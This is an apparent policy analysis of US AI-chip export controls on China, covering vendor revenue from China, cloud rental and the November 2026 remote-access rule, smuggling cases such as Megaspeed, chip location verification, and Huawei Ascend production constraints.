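The table gives revenue from China as a percentage of each company's total revenue, which shows how much each vendor depended on the country. The regional figures cover all products, so they do not show how many server CPUs each company sold there.

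| Year | Nvidia | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5.8 billion (21%) | $5.2 billion (22%) | $17.1 billion (27%) |
| 2023 | $12.3 billion (20%) | $3.4 billion (15%) | $14.9 billion (27%) |
| 2024 | $25.0 billion (19%) | $6.2 billion (24%) | $15.5 billion (29%) |
| 2025 | $19.7 billion (9%) | – | $12.7 billion (24%) |
| First half of 2026 | $12.4 billion (7%) | – | – |

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so its 2025 figure covers the year to 25 January 2026, and its half-year figure covers the six months to 26 July. The 2022 row and AMD's figures come from the companies' annual reports. Nvidia's figures for 2023 to 2025 come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which copies the table in Nvidia's latest annual report. Intel's 2023 figure is from Bullfincher, and its 2024 figure is four times the quarterly average in OpenCapital's *China Including Hong Kong*. Intel's 2025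 figure is its total revenue of $52.9 billion multiplied by the 24% share that Medici List gives.

The three companies count revenue from China differently. AMD and Intel use the customer's billing address. Nvidia did too until late 2025, when it switched to the location of the direct customer's headquarters. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) describes the old basis as shipping destination, but Nvidia's earlier annual reports specify the billing location.

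Nvidia originally reported $17.1 billion in revenue from China for the year to January 2025, but the new method gives $25.0 billion, about 46% more. Under the old method, a sale to a Chinese company through its Singapore subsidiary could count as revenue from Singapore, but it now counts as revenue from China. Nvidia's 2022 figure uses the old method, so part of the apparent jump in 2023 comes from the change in method.

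Neither method shows where the chips end up. A Taiwanese manufacturer may buy Nvidia chips to build servers for a Chinese company, and Nvidia would count the sale under Taiwan. Chinese server makers such as Lenovo also build machines for customers in other countries. Intel's figure has a similar problem because it includes processors for laptops that factories in China assemble and export.

The large changes are still informative. Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in 2024, after the United States had tightened the chip rules. H20 sales were legal that year, and China's share of Nvidia's revenue barely changed. The share fell sharply in 2025, after the H20 licence requirement, but lower sales in China explain only a small part of the drop. Sales elsewhere grew so quickly that China's share would have fallen from 19% to about 11% even if Nvidia had again earned $25.0 billion from China.

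Intel's revenue from China fell by about 18% in 2025, even though US export controls didn't restrict most of its products. Possible causes include competition from AMD, Beijing's preference for domestic processors and Intel's own supply problems. Any CPU boom was too small to raise Intel's total sales in China that year.

### What replaced the lost GPU sales

In the three months to April 2026, Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China was $4.55 billion, down from $9.66 billion a year earlier. About 90% of the fall came from the loss of H20 sales, which had been $4.6 billion in the earlier quarter and were no longer possible. CPU sales replaced almost none of this revenue. The planned Vera test order, at roughly $12 million, would replace less than 0.3% of the lost H20 sales.

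Between the same two quarters, Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in the United States rose from $25.7 billion to $63.8 billion, an increase more than seven times as large as the decline in China.

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers then recovered somewhat, to $7.88 billion in the quarter to July 2026. This was almost double the figure a year earlier, even though Hopper chips shipped to China brought in less than $0.9 billion. Gaming and workstation cards probably made up much of the rest, but are unlikely to explain all of it, since the whole division that includes them brought in only $7.2 billion worldwide. Chinese customers were therefore probably also buying networking equipment or other data-centre products, some of which may have gone to other countries. Licensed H200 sales were only a small part of Nvidia's business with Chinese companies.

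In the quarter to October, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, up $58.8 billion from a year earlier. Its licensed Hopper sales in China, at $2.4 billion, could account for only about 4% of that growth. According to VectorShift's summary of an investor call, Jensen Huang estimated in November 2025 that data-centre chip sales in China could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia, which is less than the one-year increase in its quarterly revenue.

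Vera contributed to that growth, but mostly as part of systems that Nvidia could not sell in China. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that systems combining Vera CPUs with Rubin GPUs brought in $20 billion in their first quarter. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, with none from data-centre computing chips in China.

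The $50 billion estimate probably overstates what Nvidia lost, because it is Nvidia's own estimate of its opportunity and ignores limits on production. Nvidia's large cloud customers were short of chips throughout this period, so some chips that it could not sell in China went to buyers elsewhere. The H20s and H200s that Nvidia had already built for Chinese customers were a more direct loss. Nvidia's sales in China have also become less profitable, because it has had to absorb the entire 25% tariff on H200s.

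Higher CPU prices mainly helped Intel and AMD, which had lost far less GPU business than Nvidia. Intel's data-centre and AI division had revenue of $16.9 billion in 2025. If 24% of that came from China, the same share as for the whole company, the division's China revenue was about $4.1 billion. A 40% price rise on everything it sold there would add $1.6 billion a year, about a third of what Nvidia had earned from H20s in ten weeks. The real gain was probably smaller, since only some prices rose that much.

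AMD is the only company whose CPU sales might have replaced a meaningful part of its lost accelerator revenue. In May 2025 it estimated that the licence requirement would cost it about $1.5 billion in revenue that year. To recover that through a 40% price rise alone, AMD would have needed existing server CPU sales in China of about $3.75 billion a year, or 60% of its total revenue there in 2024. That share seems high because the total also included PC chips and accelerators. AMD could have recovered more by selling extra CPUs, but the shortage limited its supply.

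### Whether lost sales weakened research budgets

Chip companies often argue that revenue from China pays for the research that keeps them ahead, so controls could weaken the American lead they are supposed to protect. Nvidia's accounts do little to support this argument so far. Its operating expenses, which include research and administration, rose from $5.8 billion in the October 2025 quarter to $9.2 billion a year later. In the latest quarter it also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends, three times its operating expenses. Nvidia could have spent much more on research, and extra profits from China might also have gone mostly to shareholders.

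AMD also increased its research spending, from about $6.5 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion in 2025, despite its losses on the MI308.

Intel is the only one of the three whose spending fell. It spent $4.4 billion on research, marketing and administration in the last quarter of 2025, 14% less than a year earlier. Its revenue from China fell in 2025, but its total revenue fell by only 0.5%, so sales elsewhere made up for almost all of the decline. Intel was also cutting costs after losing $18.8 billion in 2024, mostly because of factory problems and large write-downs. The controls had affected some of its CPU sales, notably in May 2024, when BIS revoked its licence to supply Huawei, but they were not a major cause of that loss.

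The argument could become stronger if the AI boom ends. Nvidia can ignore a market worth tens of billions of dollars while customers elsewhere want more chips than it can make. If those customers cut their orders, sales to China would matter much more to its research budget, and Nvidia would still have $390 billion of supply commitments.

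## Chips used through foreign data centres and smuggling

Nvidia's China revenue figures exclude sales of many of the chips that Chinese companies use. Cloud companies in places such as Malaysia own some of these chips and rent them out over the internet. Smugglers brought others into China. Smuggling has always broken US law, but renting chips abroad was largely legal until November 2026, and some of it still is.

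### How much Chinese companies rent

Most of the rented chips are outside the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that puts the share in American data centres at about 13%. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that share. The report estimates that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers (range 10,000 to 200,000).

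If ByteDance rents between half and all of the American share, the central estimate implies that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 460,000 to 920,000 top Blackwell chips worldwide. At the bottom of the range for ByteDance, the total would still be at least 77,000. Nvidia probably sold fewer than 100,000 of the slower H200s to China in its best quarter of licensed sales. Renting has probably given Chinese companies much more computing power than licensed sales have.

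SemiAnalysis expects Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. Rogelberg also cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Chinese spending on computing in American data centres will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That spending is hard to reconcile with 60,000 chips, which would cost $3 billion at an assumed $50,000 each, including each chip's share of the server and the building. Even 200,000 chips would cost only $10 billion.

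Chinese companies have a reason to avoid American data centres, because US intelligence agencies can collect information more easily in the US, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in May. Some of ByteDance's American chips may also have little to do with Chinese AI development, since the company still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business, which needs its own computing power.

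### Whether renting differs from owning

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He called remote access "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. He was right that the government had knowingly allowed it, since BIS had taken the position in 2009 that computing power was not an export.

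Renting out chips leaves the United States some control that selling them gives up, because a cloud company can cut off a customer and a government can order it to. This threat matters for inference, since a chatbot running on rented chips stops working when access ends. It is much weaker for training, because the customer can copy the finished model to China as a file. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about nine minutes. Cutting off the customer after that would prevent the next training run but would not recover the model.

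Concern about training seems to have prompted the government to act. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was mapping these rentals in August 2026, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew attention to them.

### What the November 2026 rule restricts

The rule that took effect on 19 November does not ban renting itself, but a seller may need a licence depending on what it knows about a data centre's Chinese customers. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the licence requirement by ignoring obvious signs.

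According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies if the data centre provides Chinese-headquartered companies with a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. That is about 333 B200s or 758 H100s, a cluster that is small by current standards but still useful. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800-hours to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. The H800 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so a cluster just under the threshold could repeat that training run in about five months, though training a leading model in late 2026 would take far longer.

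The threshold counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one cluster between two buildings. The licence requirement also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals can be contested, so operators may also face disputes over past business.

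The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule but says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. This arrangement is unusual and suggests that the push for tighter limits came from outside the bureau.

The remote-access rule exempts data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it. The exemption leaves a large gap, since ByteDance's estimated 60,000 chips in the United States would have at least 180 times the total processing performance (TPP) that triggers a licence requirement abroad.

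The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap by letting BIS control remote access to chips wherever they are. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. Negotiators have reportedly put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, and this act is not among them. The act would leave the content of the rules to BIS, including the threshold at which they apply. A threshold set too low would cover Chinese companies that rent a few chips to run a website.

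A second House bill, the Cloud Security Act, is much milder. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said it would give companies the legal clarity to make such reports. A cloud company would still have little commercial reason to report a large customer.

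### Nvidia's 51% demand

Nvidia had reportedly begun to limit these rentals two weeks before the government did. The Financial Times, citing five people, reported that Nvidia told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The demand applied only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally, and the company neither confirmed nor denied it.

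A cap on the share of a cloud company's sales that comes from Chinese customers only loosely limits the computing power they can rent. A company with 10,000 B200s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, about 15 times the amount that now requires a licence, and could rent more to them as its other business grew. The demand for this cap would mainly have affected companies that existed to serve Chinese customers, which were also the most likely to embarrass Nvidia. The demand was unwritten, so it is hard for outsiders to check. The BIS rule is now the tighter limit for most foreign data centres.

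### How many chips smugglers move

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because each method detects only some shipments. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a median estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate draws on public reports of smuggling, so it depends heavily on assumptions about how much goes unreported.

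*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Smuggling could explain the gap. Because US law forbids the shipments, smugglers have more reason to lie about a server's destination to Malaysian officials than to Chinese ones.

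The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. China records imports by the country where goods were made, while an exporting country records where it sends them. A server built in Malaysia and sent legally through Singapore could therefore appear in one set of records and not the other. The figures also cover all servers, so some may not have contained restricted chips.

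*Covert Compute* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only documented cases. In six months of Chinese procurement records, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

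The table converts the values into numbers of chips at $30,000 per chip, roughly what the universities paid. The converted numbers are only a guide, because servers contain other expensive parts and prices vary. The table also includes two American criminal cases.

| Evidence | Period | Value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security's estimate | 2024 | – | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
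| Gap in Malaysian and Chinese trade records (Juniewicz) | 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion | 107,000 |
| Super Micro charges | – | $2.5 billion | 83,000 |
| Hao Global case | October 2024 to May 2025 | $160 million | 5,300 |
| Diverted shipments (C4ADS) | 2023–2025 | $13.4 million | 450 |
| University purchases (C4ADS) | July 2025 to January 2026 | $1.7 million | 56 |

The rows may overlap, so their total would be unreliable. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The Super Micro charges support this view. If prosecutors are right, a single scheme moved more than 180 times the value of all the shipments C4ADS traced. The think tank's lowest figure of 10,000 chips now looks too low, at least as a yearly average since 2024.

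The 56 university chips would barely fill seven servers, but they matter because most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, which the controls are officially meant to keep from getting American chips. A military laboratory may need only a few dozen chips, so controls that greatly reduce the total number of chips can still fail to stop the users of most concern.

Black-market prices suggest that smugglers have not met demand. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) puts the price of a smuggled rack of B300s, a later Blackwell chip, at $2.8 million after a sharp rise. If smuggled chips were plentiful, competition between sellers would push prices down.

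### Prosecutions and enforcement capacity

The largest known American case involves Super Micro, a Californian server maker. In 2026 prosecutors charged several of its senior employees, alleging that they smuggled about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China, according to Stan. In an earlier case, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

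Other governments do not automatically enforce American export law. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case about servers worth $390 million, accusing them of deceiving suppliers about where the servers would go. Singapore could act because the alleged lies broke its own law. If a middleman cannot be shown to have lied, the United States may have to rely on diplomacy or put the middleman's company on the Entity List.

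BIS has few people to look for such cases. Congress gave the bureau about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026, and that money also pays for writing rules and reviewing licence applications. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth more than ten times the 2026 budget. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security reported that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. If that officer inspected ten eight-chip servers every working day, checking 140,000 chips would take about seven years.

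The November rule adds to this workload because BIS must now handle licences for advanced chips going to five more countries and applications from data centres with Chinese customers. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft report, told Rogelberg that smuggling networks would probably shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe as Southeast Asia became harder to smuggle through. BIS would then need to watch more places, though the governments there have more capacity to investigate and generally cooperate closely with Washington.

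Strict enforcement could greatly widen the American lead over China in computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) modelled a crackdown on smuggling and remote access together with an end to H200 licences, and found that the lead would rise from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese companies would have half as much computing power. The model changes all three things at once, so it does not show how much smuggling contributes on its own.

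### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, shows how hard it can be to tell legal rental from smuggling. It bought Nvidia hardware and supplied computing power to Chinese customers, which was legal if the chips stayed in the declared data centres. US investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China. C4ADS puts Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025 and found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Rogelberg puts the value of the chips Megaspeed is suspected of funnelling to China at $7.5 billion or more. Nobody has shown publicly how much of this hardware, if any, went to China illegally, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

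The case dominated the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December. Tim Scott, the Republican chair, cited "troubling reports" of chips going to Chinese-owned companies and of Chinese developers remotely using other chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and of lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China. She said he may have lied to regulators too.

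Huang and Nvidia had long denied that its chips were being smuggled, but he told senators that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with every export control and had never knowingly diverted chips. Nvidia's chips pass through server makers and cloud companies, and Huang attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer".

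Huang did not concede that Megaspeed was involved. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that when Warren challenged Nvidia's earlier statements that it had found no evidence of diversion, Huang replied that they were not a lie, because he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Nvidia has found no proof that it did, but is still investigating Megaspeed and its affiliates.

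Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later tried to inspect Megaspeed's data centres, where many of the computers were still in boxes, and got the impression that the company did not want it to look at all of them. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation. Export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so whether Nvidia complied may depend on what its staff knew and shipped during those months.

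Huang also had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, and he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about it. The relationship may have affected how Nvidia treated Megaspeed, which was spending billions of dollars as a customer. Huang denied giving the executive confidential information and said he did not believe she was a spy.

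Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed putting the company on the Entity List for months. BIS listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November 2026, after the scandal had become public. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's investigation continues and that the general counsel's separate testimony contradicted Huang's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the same Senate committee on 17 December.

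### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make it easier to locate chips after a sale. The version introduced in May 2025 would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have location verification before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip was not at its declared location or that someone had tampered with it.

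The bill leaves the method open, but one leading proposal would locate a chip by timing a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because that round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

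A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because congestion can delay a message from a nearby chip. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it cannot prove that a chip is in China. It also works only if the key stays secret, because anyone with a copy could answer from another place.

Nvidia objected to mandatory controls in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to worry, because Chinese officials had just cited the tracking proposals when they questioned whether the H20 was safe, and buyers elsewhere might also prefer a supplier that could not locate their chips.

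The security objection is much stronger against a kill switch than against a location check. A location check needs a signature and a clock, not the power to turn the chip off or read the customer's data, though badly written software could still create a weakness. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed and deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling by locating chips, which weakens any claim that location checks are impractical. A voluntary tool is of limited use against smugglers, who can decline to run it, so the case for a legal requirement remains.

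Unpowered chips are harder to check. Huang said that computers often stay in boxes for weeks or months before a data centre sets them up. A boxed chip cannot respond to a check, and neither can a smuggled chip that its owner keeps offline. BIS would have to decide how long a chip may go without responding before someone inspects it in person, and it has so few officers that it could follow up only some cases. A list of unresponsive chips would still give those officers a better starting point than they have now.

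Location checks would not prevent remote access, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is. But they would have helped answer the main factual question about Megaspeed by showing how many of its chips were running in its data centres.

The act has support from both parties. It is in the same defence bill as the AI Overwatch Act, which was still awaiting final votes in both chambers on 9 December 2026.

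## Chinese-made AI chips as a substitute

Chinese companies can avoid both American licences and smugglers by buying chips made in China. Huawei sells the most, and about ten smaller Chinese firms compete with it. Their chips are slower than Nvidia's. China also cannot yet make enough of them to meet its own demand, mainly because it lacks advanced memory and the best chipmaking machines.

### Chip design

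Chinese companies have been designing AI accelerators for years. Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019, according to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech by one of its rotating chairmen (Xu, 2025).

Huawei designed its current model, the Ascend 950, around what Chinese suppliers can deliver. The previous model, the 910C, joined two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 joins two of about 400. Huawei also sells the 950 with two kinds of memory. The 950PR reads memory at 1,600 gigabytes a second and is meant for prefill, which needs little bandwidth. The 950DT reads memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second and is meant for decode and training.

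Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because fewer of them come out defective. It also thinks the 950PR uses something close to ordinary laptop memory because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was too scarce. Huawei calls this memory a low-cost HBM of its own design, but a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor for normal HBM.

### Fabrication and yield

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of the new dies. Chip factories print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. ASML has never shipped one to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the export licence since 2019 under American pressure. SMIC therefore uses older machines, whose light has a much longer wavelength, and prints the finest layers in several passes.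 Each extra pass raises the cost and the chance of a defect.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Chinese engineers are developing their own EUV machine, but Epoch AI doubts it will be ready before 2030.

Yield, the share of dies that work, falls quickly as dies get larger. A common approximation is:

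Yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Epoch AI gives one illustration in which 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only 18% of the 910C's large dies would work, compared with 35% of the 950's smaller ones, so Huawei would get about twice as much usable silicon from each wafer of 950 dies. SMIC does not publish its yields, so the true figures could be quite different.

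Even at a 35% yield, SMIC probably has enough capacity for Huawei's current output. About 140 dies of 400 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce about 50 good dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Making 1.5 million a year would take 5,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and predicted that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck.

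Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has said China's advanced factories cannot meet demand for both phone and AI chips, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). The two accounts are compatible if customers want far more than 1.5 million accelerators. Smaller designers such as Cambricon also compete for SMIC's wafers.

Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 made SMIC look more capable than it was, because many of the dies came from TSMC. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate that Huawei had stockpiled 2.9 million TSMC dies by getting around the export controls. That would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs.

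### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on Huawei's production in 2026. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Each Huawei 910C chip needs eight stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile and expects it to run out in 2026.

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to make HBM in volume. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Using these figures, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026, because turning a wafer into a finished accelerator takes about five months and many of the HBM stacks fail.

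Prices also suggest a shortage. 虎嗅网, citing Reuters, reports that quotes for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, mainly because memory cost more. The price of the 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000. Memory was in short supply worldwide, though, so US controls do not explain the whole increase.

### Packaging

A packaging plant mounts the processor dies and HBM on a shared base with very fine wiring. A fault at this stage can waste all the good parts in the package. For its estimates of earlier Ascend production, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work.

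China is relatively strong in chip packaging. Its packaging companies have decades of experience with foreign customers, and they can still import many of the tools they need. Huawei will depend more on these companies. It plans to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

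Huawei also plans to stack processor dies, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030. Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both layers have to work. At the defect rate in the earlier example, only about 1% of stacks made from two untested 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

### Software

Huawei's 910C has 79% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 and 96% of its memory bandwidth. But DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs only 60% as well, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Both hardware figures are higher than that, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from software.

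CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, is much less mature, and training on it has been particularly hard. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Running finished models is easier than training them. DeepSeek V4 already runs on the Ascend 950, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). Huawei has published CANN's code so that customers can fix problems themselves. DeepSeek has also released software that lets developers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Ascend chips, which should make switching easier in either direction.

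### How much computing power China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. To compare them with Nvidia's chips, Epoch divides each model's arithmetic speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number made. It uses 8-bit speeds for the 950 and 16-bit speeds for the 910C, which does not support the 8-bit format used. The table reproduces the calculation for 2026, with speeds in trillions of operations per second.

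| Chip | Number made | Main source of memory | Speed ÷ H100's speed | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 781 ÷ 989 = 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory | 1,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM, some smuggled | 1,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.51 | 160,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | | 880,000 |

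The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the total is also 880,000 H200 equivalents. Measured by memory bandwidth, the total is about 800,000.

About two-thirds of Huawei's output in late 2024 and 2025 was the 910C, and the rest was the older 910B, which is roughly half as fast. If the same mix applied to all of 2025, that year's 800,000 chips had the computing power of about 530,000 H100s. Huawei's output would then grow by 88% in 2026 in number of chips but by only 66% in computing power, because the 950 is slower than the 910C.

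Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, so it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach the forecast of 1.5 million for the year.

Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that China makes. On that assumption, all Chinese makers together would produce about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. By May, BIS had approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China that add up to nearly a million H100 equivalents, if they were all H200s and MI325Xs. If all of them had been delivered, they would have almost doubled China's new supply for the year, not counting smuggled and rented chips.

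### Ascend against Nvidia's current systems

The table compares single chips, using TPP, the speed measure in the US rules.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 288 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 288 | 22,000 |

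The 950DT comes closest to Nvidia's chips in memory bandwidth, with 83% of the H200's and half of the B300's. It is therefore much better at generating text than one would expect from its TPP. It has less than a fifth of the bandwidth and about 6% of the TPP of Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in 2026.

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910C chips and does about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly 1.7 times as many as Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that the Huawei system uses nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's. Each operation therefore takes about 2.3 times as much electricity.

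The CloudMatrix's power consumption is only a modest handicap. At roughly 560 kilowatts and an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would use about $390,000 of electricity a year, under 5% of its reported price of $8.2 million. Power consumption would matter more in a country where data centres struggle to get a grid connection.

Huawei's newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips across 160 cabinets. Xu claimed it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin system, which has 72 GPUs. But the SuperPoD uses 114 times as many chips, so by Xu's figures each Rubin GPU is about 17 times as fast as a 950DT.

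Connecting thousands of chips can also cause congestion. Distant chips in Huawei's SuperPoD share links, whereas every GPU in Nvidia's rack can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei's system may still do better on jobs that need several hundred chips, because data moves between Nvidia's racks at only about a ninth of the speed it moves within them. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to check whether it does.

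Prices in China suggest that buyers consider Nvidia's chips much better than comparisons on paper imply. At 80,000 yuan, a 950PR costs about 160,000 yuan per H100 equivalent. In October 2026 a Chinese university paid 437,350 yuan for an H200, almost three times as much for the same arithmetic speed. The H200's faster memory explains some of the difference, and its mature software probably explains much of the rest.

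### State support and market share

The Chinese government has encouraged purchases of domestic chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new state-funded data centres could use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The Financial Times reported a month later that the government had put Huawei's and Cambricon's AI chips on an official procurement list.

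The Financial Times reported that provinces including Gansu and Guizhou offered to cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. For a CloudMatrix, that would offset most of the extra electricity cost per operation. The central government also supports manufacturing directly. In 2024 it set up a third national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion at the time.

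Beijing has also put pressure on private companies by limiting their imports of the H200. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the research firm IDC's market figures for the first half of 2026. The numbers marked "about" are calculated from the percentages.

| Maker | Share of shipments | Accelerators shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
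| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
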